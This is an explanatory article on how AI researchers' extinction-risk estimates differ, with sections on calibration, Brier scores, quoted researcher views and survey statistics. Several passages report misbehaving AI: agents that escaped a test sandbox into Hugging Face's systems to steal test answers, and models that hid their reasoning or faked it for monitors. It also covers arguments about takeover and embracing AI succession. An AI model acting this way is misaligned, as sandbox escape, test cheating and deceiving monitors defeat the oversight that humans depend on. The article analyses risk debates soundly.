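# How AI researchers' views of AI's outcomes differ, and why experts become certain of extreme moral conclusions

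## What a probability of catastrophe means and how confidence is scored

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the technology will end in catastrophe for humanity, and many state their view as a probability. The estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, gives a 99% chance of catastrophe. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, thinks the chance is effectively zero. Field (2025) introduces the dispute with these two researchers in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. In April 2024, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gave LeCun's figure as below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid strike that wipes us out. Yampolskiy's odds are 99 to 1 in favour of catastrophe and LeCun's are roughly 10,000 to 1 against,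 so they differ by a factor of about a million.

The reasons people who study the same technology differ so much about its outcomes may not explain why some of them are so sure of what follows morally, whether that nobody may build such systems or that warning about them does grave harm. Someone can expect catastrophe and have no idea what anyone would be justified in doing about it, and someone else can put the risk at 5% and be certain that all development must stop.

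### What the number counts

These estimates are usually called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". A person's p(doom) is how likely they believe it is that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad, permanent outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate it, and that each person judges for themselves how soon powerful systems will arrive, how hard they will be to align with human aims and how well governments will cope.

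Critics object that such a number has no basis. Rain forecasts rest on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a hundred years of aviation data, but AI has never caused an extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, therefore calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Some of the sceptics whose reasoning appears in *Why They Disagree* (2025) go further and argue that giving the scenarios any probability at all is invalid, because they depend on unknown mechanisms. The objection has force, but it applies to 0.01% as much as to 99%, and LeCun himself regards any guess as a wild one, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A judgement is still needed, because a government that ignores the danger is treating it as small, whether or not anyone writes down a figure. But the lack of data does undermine precision,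 so nobody has grounds for distinguishing 99.9% from 99.99%.

The figure also depends on which outcomes a person counts. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may go on living, even prosperously, but with no realistic way to regain influence over civilisation's direction. A disaster that killed a billion people would be none of these if the survivors could rebuild. Because extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe, it can't be the more probable of the two, but it may be much less probable. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, put the chance that most humans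 die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in that period at 46%.

Yampolskiy's number raises the same difficulty. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he lists several bad endings, among them universal death, mass suffering, a loss of meaning once machines do all the work, and a safe life without control, "like animals in a zoo". Yet when Info-Tech Research Group interviewed him, the host introduced him as giving odds of over 99% that superintelligence kills all humans within a hundred years. That is a much narrower event. (Superintelligence means a system superior to humans in every domain; artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means one that can do whatever a human can.)

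A probability of catastrophe also depends on the time limit. When Fridman asked Yampolskiy for the probability that superintelligent AI destroys human civilisation, Yampolskiy replied, "What's the timeframe?", and Fridman proposed a hundred years. King (2024) complains in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that people use the same term for death within five to ten years, death within 80 to 200 years, death shortly after AGI and death shortly after superintelligence. The last two are conditional probabilities because they assume that somebody builds the system. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also a conditional claim, so a person could believe it while expecting that nobody will build the system.

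The arithmetic is simple. If the catastrophe in question can come about only through superintelligence, then

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe, if someone builds it).

Two researchers can both put the chance of fatal superintelligence this century at 9% while disagreeing about how likely it is to be built and how dangerous it would be. One might see a 10% chance that anyone builds it and a 90% chance that it would be fatal if built, while the other sees a 90% chance that it is built and a 10% chance that it would be fatal. Yudkowsky makes a related complaint in a thread that circulates as *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He wants probabilities that are conditional on what people do, and suggests that researchers instead tell each other the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

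Even a carefully worded question can leave unclear what respondents have in mind. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some researchers how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and asked others how likely the same outcome was to result from humans' inability to control AI. The second event is a case of the first, yet its median estimate was higher, at 10% against 5%. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the result is a reason not to read much into differences of a few percentage points.

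Definitions partly explain the gap between Yampolskiy's and LeCun's estimates. Yampolskiy speaks of what happens "if we create general superintelligences", and his list of bad endings is long, whereas LeCun talks about AI wiping humanity out. But even if LeCun thought there was only a one in a hundred chance that anyone would build such a system, his total of below 0.01% would imply less than a 1% chance of catastrophe once it existed. Most of the gap is therefore a real disagreement about what such systems would do.

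### A technical claim, a forecast and a moral verdict

A researcher who sounds certain about AI may be certain of a technical claim, such as "No method can keep a superintelligent system under control indefinitely"; a forecast about society, such as "Companies will build one this century despite the warnings"; or a moral verdict, such as "Nobody ought to build one."

Yampolskiy's interview combines technical, political and moral questions. He likens permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Defenders can keep up for a while, he argues, but the systems keep improving, an attacker needs to find only one flaw, and an existential risk allows no second attempt. Fridman objects that it is a big leap from getting a chatbot to do something unintended to destroying civilisation. Yampolskiy answers that the damage grows with the capability of the system that fails. Computer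 scientists can debate these claims with proofs and experiments, but whether anyone builds superintelligence depends on investors, governments and rivalry between states. His conclusion, "The only way to win this game is not to play it", also depends on how much risk people may impose on one another and how much they would lose by abstaining.

LeCun also switches between these kinds of claim. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents in which AI agents acted outside their limits, including the July 2026 hack of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. LeCun answered that the agents did what their operators had asked and that the "sandboxes", the sealed environments meant to hold them, were badly designed. This is a technical diagnosis, and it would not by itself show that firms will design better sandboxes,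 which is a forecast. When he calls it "incredibly destructive" for the heads of AI companies to say that AI could kill everyone, he is judging their conduct.

Public statements often mix estimates with verdicts, and the mixture is easy to miss. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, an opponent of extinction talk, wrote that a much-shared warning by the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was partly true and partly speculative, and that Coxon was in a position to speak to only part of it. Marcus (2026) adds in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that the media seldom make this distinction. A survey can separate the verdict from the estimate by asking about each in its own question. Field asked when "we should build AGI", and the answers ranged from never to as fast as possible.

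### Calibration, overconfidence and the Brier score

One can check forecasts, unlike verdicts, given enough of them. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Overconfidence is more certainty than one's accuracy warrants. It includes giving intervals that are too narrow, such as ranges meant to contain the true value nine times in ten that contain it only five times in ten. An overconfident probability can be too low or too high. Someone who gives 1% to events that happen one time in ten is exactly as overconfident as someone who gives 99% to events that happen nine times in ten.

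The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, turns a record of forecasts into one figure. For each event, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the difference. The score is the average:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Scores run from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain and right, to 1, for one who is always certain and wrong, so lower is better. Because the errors are squared, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she actually believes.

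If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance and six happen, her squared error is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, for each of those six and 0.9², or 0.81, for each of the other four.

| Probability given to all ten events | Cost of the six that happened | Cost of the four that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 | 4 × 0.81 = 3.24 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 6 × 0.16 = 0.96 | 4 × 0.36 = 1.44 | 0.24 |
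| 50% | 6 × 0.25 = 1.50 | 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 | 0.25 |

She would have scored better by saying 60%, or even 50%. Nearly all of her score comes from the four confident misses. When a forecaster gives the same probability p to every event and a share r of them happens, the score equals r(1 − r) + (p − r)². Here r(1 − r) is 0.24, the best possible score for anyone who gives all ten events the same probability, and (p − r)² is 0.09, which is what her overconfidence added. Calibration is only part of skill, though. A forecaster who said 60% every time would be well calibrated without knowing which six events would happen, and someone who did know could have scored 0.

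If each event really had a 90% chance, independently of the rest, six or fewer would happen in only about one of every eighty sets of ten. Ten events are therefore enough to cast serious doubt on the 90% forecaster, but far too few to tell a 60% forecaster from a 50% one.

A single event is an even worse test, because its frequency can only be 0 or 1. Even a reasonable forecast of 10% will miss whatever happens, and only a forecast of 0% or 100% can match. If humanity is still alive and in charge after a hundred years, Yampolskiy's forecast of 99% will score 0.98, a forecast of 10% will score 0.01, and LeCun's will score almost 0. Yampolskiy would rightly look badly wrong, since he gave that outcome one chance in a hundred. But a safe century would also occur nine times in ten if the true risk were 10%, and half the time if it were 50%, so it could not show whether LeCun had judged the risk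 well or had been overconfident and lucky. A catastrophe would leave the same doubt about Yampolskiy.

A forecast of human extinction can never be scored as correct, because nobody would survive to score it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague expert forecasts, which was to tie each one to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that waiting "is not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. Shendruk remarks that religious predictions of the end of the world have so far all been wrong, but anyone alive to check would find that record whether the danger had been slight or great. Disempowerment would leave witnesses, though they might disagree about whether it was permanent. A conditional forecast cannot be scored if its condition is never met. If governments prevent anyone from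 building superintelligence, for example, nobody will learn what it would have done.

That leaves indirect evidence, mainly a person's forecasting record on questions that do resolve. Harford mentions a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe losses of that size and may learn something from them about larger ones. How much they can learn depends on whether large disasters would have the same causes as small ones. A good record of forecasting fraud or industrial accidents might not carry over to forecasting disasters caused by a system that can outwit its makers.

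### Extreme moral positions

An extreme moral position is a judgment about what to do that has very high stakes, is rejected by most people, and is held with little doubt. For example, one person might be sure that a state would be right to risk nuclear war to shut down a data centre. Another might be sure that a company would be right to accept a one-in-ten chance of human extinction for the cures and wealth that AI could bring. A high or low p(doom) is not an extreme moral position, because it is not a judgment about what to do. A drastic proposal made with real hesitation is not one either. A position can also stop being extreme if most people no longer reject it, even if its content and the arguments for it stay the same.

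A position can be extreme in this sense and still be right. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in colonial Pennsylvania, condemned all slaveholding at a time when many prosperous Quakers owned slaves, and in 1738 the Quakers of Philadelphia disowned him. In 1776 they banned their own members from owning slaves. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that murdered people by releasing nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also acted on a verdict that nearly everyone rejected. The strength and unpopularity of a conviction therefore don't show whether it is right. A Brier score can't show this either, because a moral verdict never has an outcome that can be recorded as 0 or 1. Later generations may come to agree with the verdict, which is some evidence for it, but they can be mistaken too.

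## What prominent researchers have said in public

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, signed it, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. LeCun did not sign. The statement gives no probability and proposes no policy, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both sign it. Seeing how far the signers and their critics differ requires going through their individual statements, with dates and wording.

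### Sceptics of catastrophe

LeCun gave some of his reasons at a discussion of industrial AI in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, he called an AI takeover science fiction. He said today's systems are not clever enough to control people, and that outside mathematics and software they mostly reproduce knowledge humans already have. He also said that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that building AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no machine with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule over us.

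Many worried researchers accept the point about today's systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios notes, also concluded that these systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The argument from gradual progress is the one that matters, and LeCun's exception for mathematics and software makes it harder to defend, because much of AI research is writing software and those who fear a sudden jump expect it to come from AI that improves AI.

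The headline of Forlini's interview slightly alters his words by applying "zero concerns" to human extinction. In the article, he uses that phrase about the recent incidents with runaway agents, which he considers "totally preventable". He says he is not worried "at all" about extinction.

Marcus expressed a narrower doubt in September 2026, when he told readers that they need not worry about humanity disappearing within five years. He also wrote that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong and that Hinton's figure for extinction is "not grounded on science". Although he rejects Hinton's figure, Huang said in the same interview that AI companies should not ship systems they lack control of.

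### Great benefit with serious risk

Hassabis refuses to give a p(doom). He told Lex Fridman in July 2025 that a figure would imply a precision nobody has, but that the risk is certainly not zero and probably not negligible. He expects AI to help cure diseases and find new sources of energy, and he calls himself a cautious optimist. Since nobody yet knows how hard it will be to control advanced systems, he wants much more research on the question before they arrive.

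In October 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, and in 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Neither phrase means extinction, but journalists tend to set the 25% beside estimates of extinction risk. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), for example, it follows Hinton's range for human extinction. Amodei also sees large potential benefits, and suggested in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten.

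By September 2026 he was calling on the whole industry to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had just written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Both companies released new models that month. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that by pacing the companies mean "don't speed up a lot", in a report The Jerusalem Post published as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026).

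### One chance in ten or more

People cite Hinton's estimate more than anyone else's, usually as 10% to 20%. He has in fact given several, and of different things.

| Date | Hinton's estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 50% as his own view; 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of others | The "existential threat" from AI |
| April 2025 | 10–20% | AI taking control from humans |
| 9 September 2026 | 10% is not unreasonable; 1% would be foolish | Human extinction |
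| 21 October 2026 | 1% | AI destroying us |

The April 2025 figure comes from *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025). The September remarks, made on the BBC's *Newsnight*, appear in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The 1% is in the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), an interview in the English edition of *El País*. Unless there was a translation error between English and Spanish, Hinton gave as his own estimate a number he had called foolish six weeks earlier.

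He would probably not be embarrassed by this, since he has said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", and he told the *Guardian* in October 2026 that he was not predicting anything specific. He said that if you heard a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, you wouldn't get on. That argument would work about as well at 5%. His sense of timing has changed more steadily. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and he now thinks it is ten or less.

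Hinton explained in 2024 that he did not state his own view, which was over 50%, because other people thought the risk was lower. He said his familiar estimate of 10% to 20% took account of what everyone he knew thought. That estimate therefore partly reflects his colleagues' opinions, and treating it as independent of those opinions counts some of them twice.

He worries because a capable system does not need malice to be dangerous. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that such a system, given a goal, may work out intermediate goals of its own, which could include getting rid of people. In November 2026 he warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in an interview with Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. He was also pleased that Anthropic was warning people about its own technology.

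Bengio told Australia's ABC in July 2023 that he put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%. He based this partly on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn on humanity at scale. By October 2025 he was putting less weight on the number, and told the *Wall Street Journal* that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. A year later, as Constantin reports, he and Hinton joined some 400 scientists in an open letter asking for a global body to write rules for containing models capable of hacking and to log any failures.

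In September 2026, two safety researchers at AI companies gave estimates of the chance that AI kills all humans. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put it at more than 10% within the next decade. He thinks Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan for aligning a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance was at least 10%, with no time limit, and called that "ridiculously high". Hubinger's claim is stronger because it covers only the next ten years.

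In 2023, Christiano estimated a 46% chance of an irreversibly spoiled future. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", without giving a number. Since "meaningful" could mean 2% or 30%, this view may be milder than his earlier one, or it may be more alarming because the risk is so near.

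### Near certainty

Axios gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%, while others report 99%. The chance of a good outcome is a hundred times smaller with the first figure, but his argument against lasting control is the same with either.

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow an AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, but nobody can read the system's aims off the numbers. A system that behaves well in training may turn out to have aims its engineers did not intend. They compare this to evolution, which shaped humans to seek out energy-rich food, only for humans to invent sweeteners with no energy in them. In their view, a superintelligence with strange aims would not need people, would have other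 uses for the matter and energy that keep them alive, and would win any conflict. They add that engineers could not learn from failures the way they did with rockets, because the first one would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their certainty by distinguishing easy predictions from hard ones. If you drop an ice cube into hot water, nobody can predict where each molecule will end up, but anybody can predict that the ice will melt. Similarly, they claim to know that superintelligence would kill us, but not when it will come or how it would do so. A critic can accept the distinction and still doubt that this is an easy case, because people have seen ice melt many times but have never observed a superintelligence.

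### Employees speak out in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that capabilities will then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, because competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. The site lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and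 Meta*, gives a slightly higher count.

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they don't want a pause. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group, saw "strong consensus". The signers agreed on the request, but the comments they added show how differently they see the danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and of what it would take to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will transform the world as electricity did, people should be deliberate about introducing it.

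Six weeks later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years. In a thread on X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out, and that senior staff say so in private but choose milder words for the press. Hubinger gave his figure in a reply to this thread. Some people took the reply for a blunder and others for marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

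Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected other replies, with a wider range of views than those in the headlines. Anna Wang of Anthropic called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know what probability to give literal extinction. He thought AI could go badly in several ways, and that at the present "terrifying" pace humanity would need luck to avoid them all.

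Coxon's central claim is about what his colleagues believe, and his account is useful evidence of that. Marcus valued the thread for the same reason, though he thinks the extinction scenario is absurd. But someone who says AI "could kill us all" might put the probability at 1% or at 50%, so even complete agreement with that statement would not establish how large the risk is. Not everyone who took the danger seriously wanted to slow down, either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered the same day that a pause was impossible "because the Chinese won't pause".

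On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources, who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

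Most of this is about systems that already exist, so it is better evidence than a guess about the 2030s. But it is secondhand, and "many" could be a large or small share of the total. An employee can also think a model is unfit for release without thinking that it, or any successor, will end humanity.

### Succession, enforcement and the cost of delay

Some public figures have used forecasts to draw drastic conclusions about what people should do. Their writing is often more careful than summaries of it, though sometimes only slightly.

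In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), said that "we should not resist succession, but embrace and prepare for it". He asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient, and quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children and thought people should bow out once they had nothing left to contribute. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable because no single authority runs the world or could enforce one view of how it should go, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time.

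A person could accept all of these forecasts and still dread the outcome. Sutton also makes a moral claim, that we should welcome the outcome, or at least that welcoming it is acceptable. He sees the universe moving from things that replicate to things that are designed, and thinks humans can choose to regard the new beings as offspring and be proud of them. In the interview he softened this position, saying that the successors might be augmented humans as well as machines and that he wanted change to be voluntary, not imposed. He did not explain how a whole species would consent.

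On 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky responded in *TIME* to an open letter that had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He had declined to sign it because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions is that everyone on Earth dies, and that a system built in one country would kill people in all the others. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He said states should track sales of AI chips and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building one. He also said nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent such runs.

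Many readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes, which he denied. He explained in an addendum that he meant the kind of force that backs any law or treaty, which states would use predictably against those who had fair warning. He also wrote that violence by individuals would be wrong and would not work. The addendum rules out much of what critics attributed to him, but he did not withdraw the claim that states should risk nuclear war to enforce the ban.

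Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, drew the opposite conclusion in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He argued that AI can save lives in medicine and prevent many common kinds of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so any slowing of AI will cause deaths. He called deaths that AI would have prevented, had nobody stopped its development, "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" among the ideas he opposes, but added that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people.

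Delay can kill, for example when patients are waiting for a new drug, but the manifesto doesn't estimate how many people a given delay would kill. It also doesn't account for people whom faster development might kill. Andreessen had addressed that second point in an essay that June, *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argued that AI is mathematics and code, is not alive, and wants nothing. Andreessen's moral verdict depends on a p(doom) near zero, much as Yudkowsky's depends on a high one. Sutton's doesn't depend on a low probability, because he expects machines to take over and doesn't consider that doom.

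### Whose words reach the public

These people were not chosen at random. Journalists ask Hinton because he won a Nobel Prize, and Yampolskiy partly because his estimate of the risk is so high. Zeteo chose nine people to illustrate a headline about AI killing us all. Nanda's estimate comes from videos that Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, made with researchers who wanted to warn the public. Colleagues who put the risk at half a percent, or who have never thought about it, had little reason to take part. A count of signatures also leaves out people who read the text and declined to sign, and people who never saw it. Wang and Coxon can speak for the people they know, but researchers may well spend most of their time with colleagues who think as they do.

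Even among researchers who speak publicly, some get far more attention than others. When Zeteo copied the posts, Hubinger's "more than 10%" had 40 million views, and Wolfe's admission that he did not know his probability had half a million. Estimates can also be misattributed, as when 凤凰网 credited Hubinger's to Coxon. Finding out how many researchers hold each of these views requires asking everyone in a defined group the same question.

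## Surveys that ask AI researchers for probabilities

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 about where their field is heading. Katja Grace led all four surveys. The claim that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of human extinction usually comes from one of the first three. It is a fair report of one statistic, but it leaves out how much the answers varied and what the questions counted as a catastrophe.

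### Who answered, and what the survey asked

Grace selected experts who had recently published at leading venues, rather than choosing them by reputation. In 2022 her team invited a random half of the previous year's authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and 738 took part, a response rate of 17%. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues report in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (October 2025) that they found addresses for 20,066 authors. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded, or 15%. The team offered each participant $50, or an equal donation, for a survey that took about 15 minutes. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.

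Everyone in the 2023 survey got a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question asked them to assume that such machines will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The best outcome was "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Between them were a future that is good on balance, one that is roughly neutral and one that is bad on balance.

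Near the end, each respondent also received one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Two were the questions already mentioned, about "future AI advances" and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was about AI advances, with a time limit of 100 years.

| Question (2023) | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
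|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

### Why the mean is three times the median

On the plain question about AI advances, half the respondents gave 5% or less, yet the mean answer was 16.2%. The mean is higher because an answer can be at most 5 points below 5% but up to 95 points above it. For example, the ten invented answers 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80% have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.4%. The 80% answer makes up almost half of their total. Without it, the mean would drop to 9.3% and the median would still be 5%.

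The real answers were about as spread out as the invented ones. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, the middle half of the real answers covered 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more.

Newspapers can correctly report the same survey's result as "5%", which is the median, or "one in six", which is the mean. The median is the middle researcher's answer. The mean gives every respondent's probability equal weight, so it is more relevant to a decision that rests on the group's combined judgement. However, a minority with very high estimates can raise the mean substantially, and they may or may not have thought harder than the rest.

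The distribution also roughly shows how common well-known researchers' views are. Hinton's 10% to 20% is above the middle but ordinary, since between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. Yampolskiy's much higher estimate is unusual, because on the question with five outcomes, only one respondent in ten gave the worst outcome even 25%. Views like LeCun's are harder to count. About 64% of respondents gave both the best and the worst outcome a probability above zero, so at most 36% gave the worst outcome zero, and some of those may have been rounding down from half a percent.

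### Most respondents were unsure

Asking for five probabilities shows how likely respondents think good outcomes are as well as bad ones, which a single p(doom) does not. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, something like extinction. That 48% made up about a third of the whole sample. Of the respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

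Among academics, the median probabilities were 10% for extremely good, 25% for on balance good, 20% for neutral, 15% for on balance bad and 5% for extremely bad. The medians for people in industry were similar. (Medians of separate items need not add up to 100%.) Much of the disagreement is within individual respondents, who give some probability to both good and bad outcomes, rather than between believers and deniers.

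Respondents who were unsure about the outcome still had views on what to do, and those views did not follow neatly from the probabilities. About 70% thought society should give AI safety research more priority. But when asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. On another question, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. At least some researchers must therefore put the danger at a few percent and also think that most of the public discussion of it is confused, and these two views are consistent.

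Experience made little difference. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance was 58% overall, 59% among those with over 1,000 citations and 56% among those with over 10,000. It was somewhat lower, at 48%, among people who had spent twenty years or more in their current field.

### Did the questions create the worry?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited to take the survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought that almost any answer to such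 a question could be used to support alarm.

He is right about the assumption. A researcher who thinks machines will never do every task better than people cannot say so in the five-outcome question, since every answer is conditional on such machines existing. But the assumption does not explain the headline figures, because the three questions about extinction or disempowerment do not contain it, and their means are all higher than the five-outcome question's. His strongest remaining point is that respondents reached those three questions after the survey had already asked them to imagine such machines.

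His broader complaint is that asking about extinction suggests it is a real possibility. AI Impacts replies to its critics in a long *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Its main answer is that the result holds across four different wordings, with medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%. It adds that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction from AI.

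Comparing the four wordings rules out the possibility that the result depends on, for example, the phrase "inability to control" or the lack of a time limit. It is a poor test of Dietterich's complaint, because all four wordings name human extinction and ask for a percentage. The median was the same for extinction within 100 years as for extinction at any time, although the first should be less likely, and much less likely for anyone who expects powerful AI to take many decades. This fits the idea that many respondents were expressing a general sense of a small but serious risk and would have written "5%" under almost any wording.

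Elsewhere in the same survey, the format of a question changed the answers a great deal. Respondents put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when they were given the probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when they were given years and asked for the probabilities. The combined forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues treat these discrepancies as a sign that the forecasts are unreliable.

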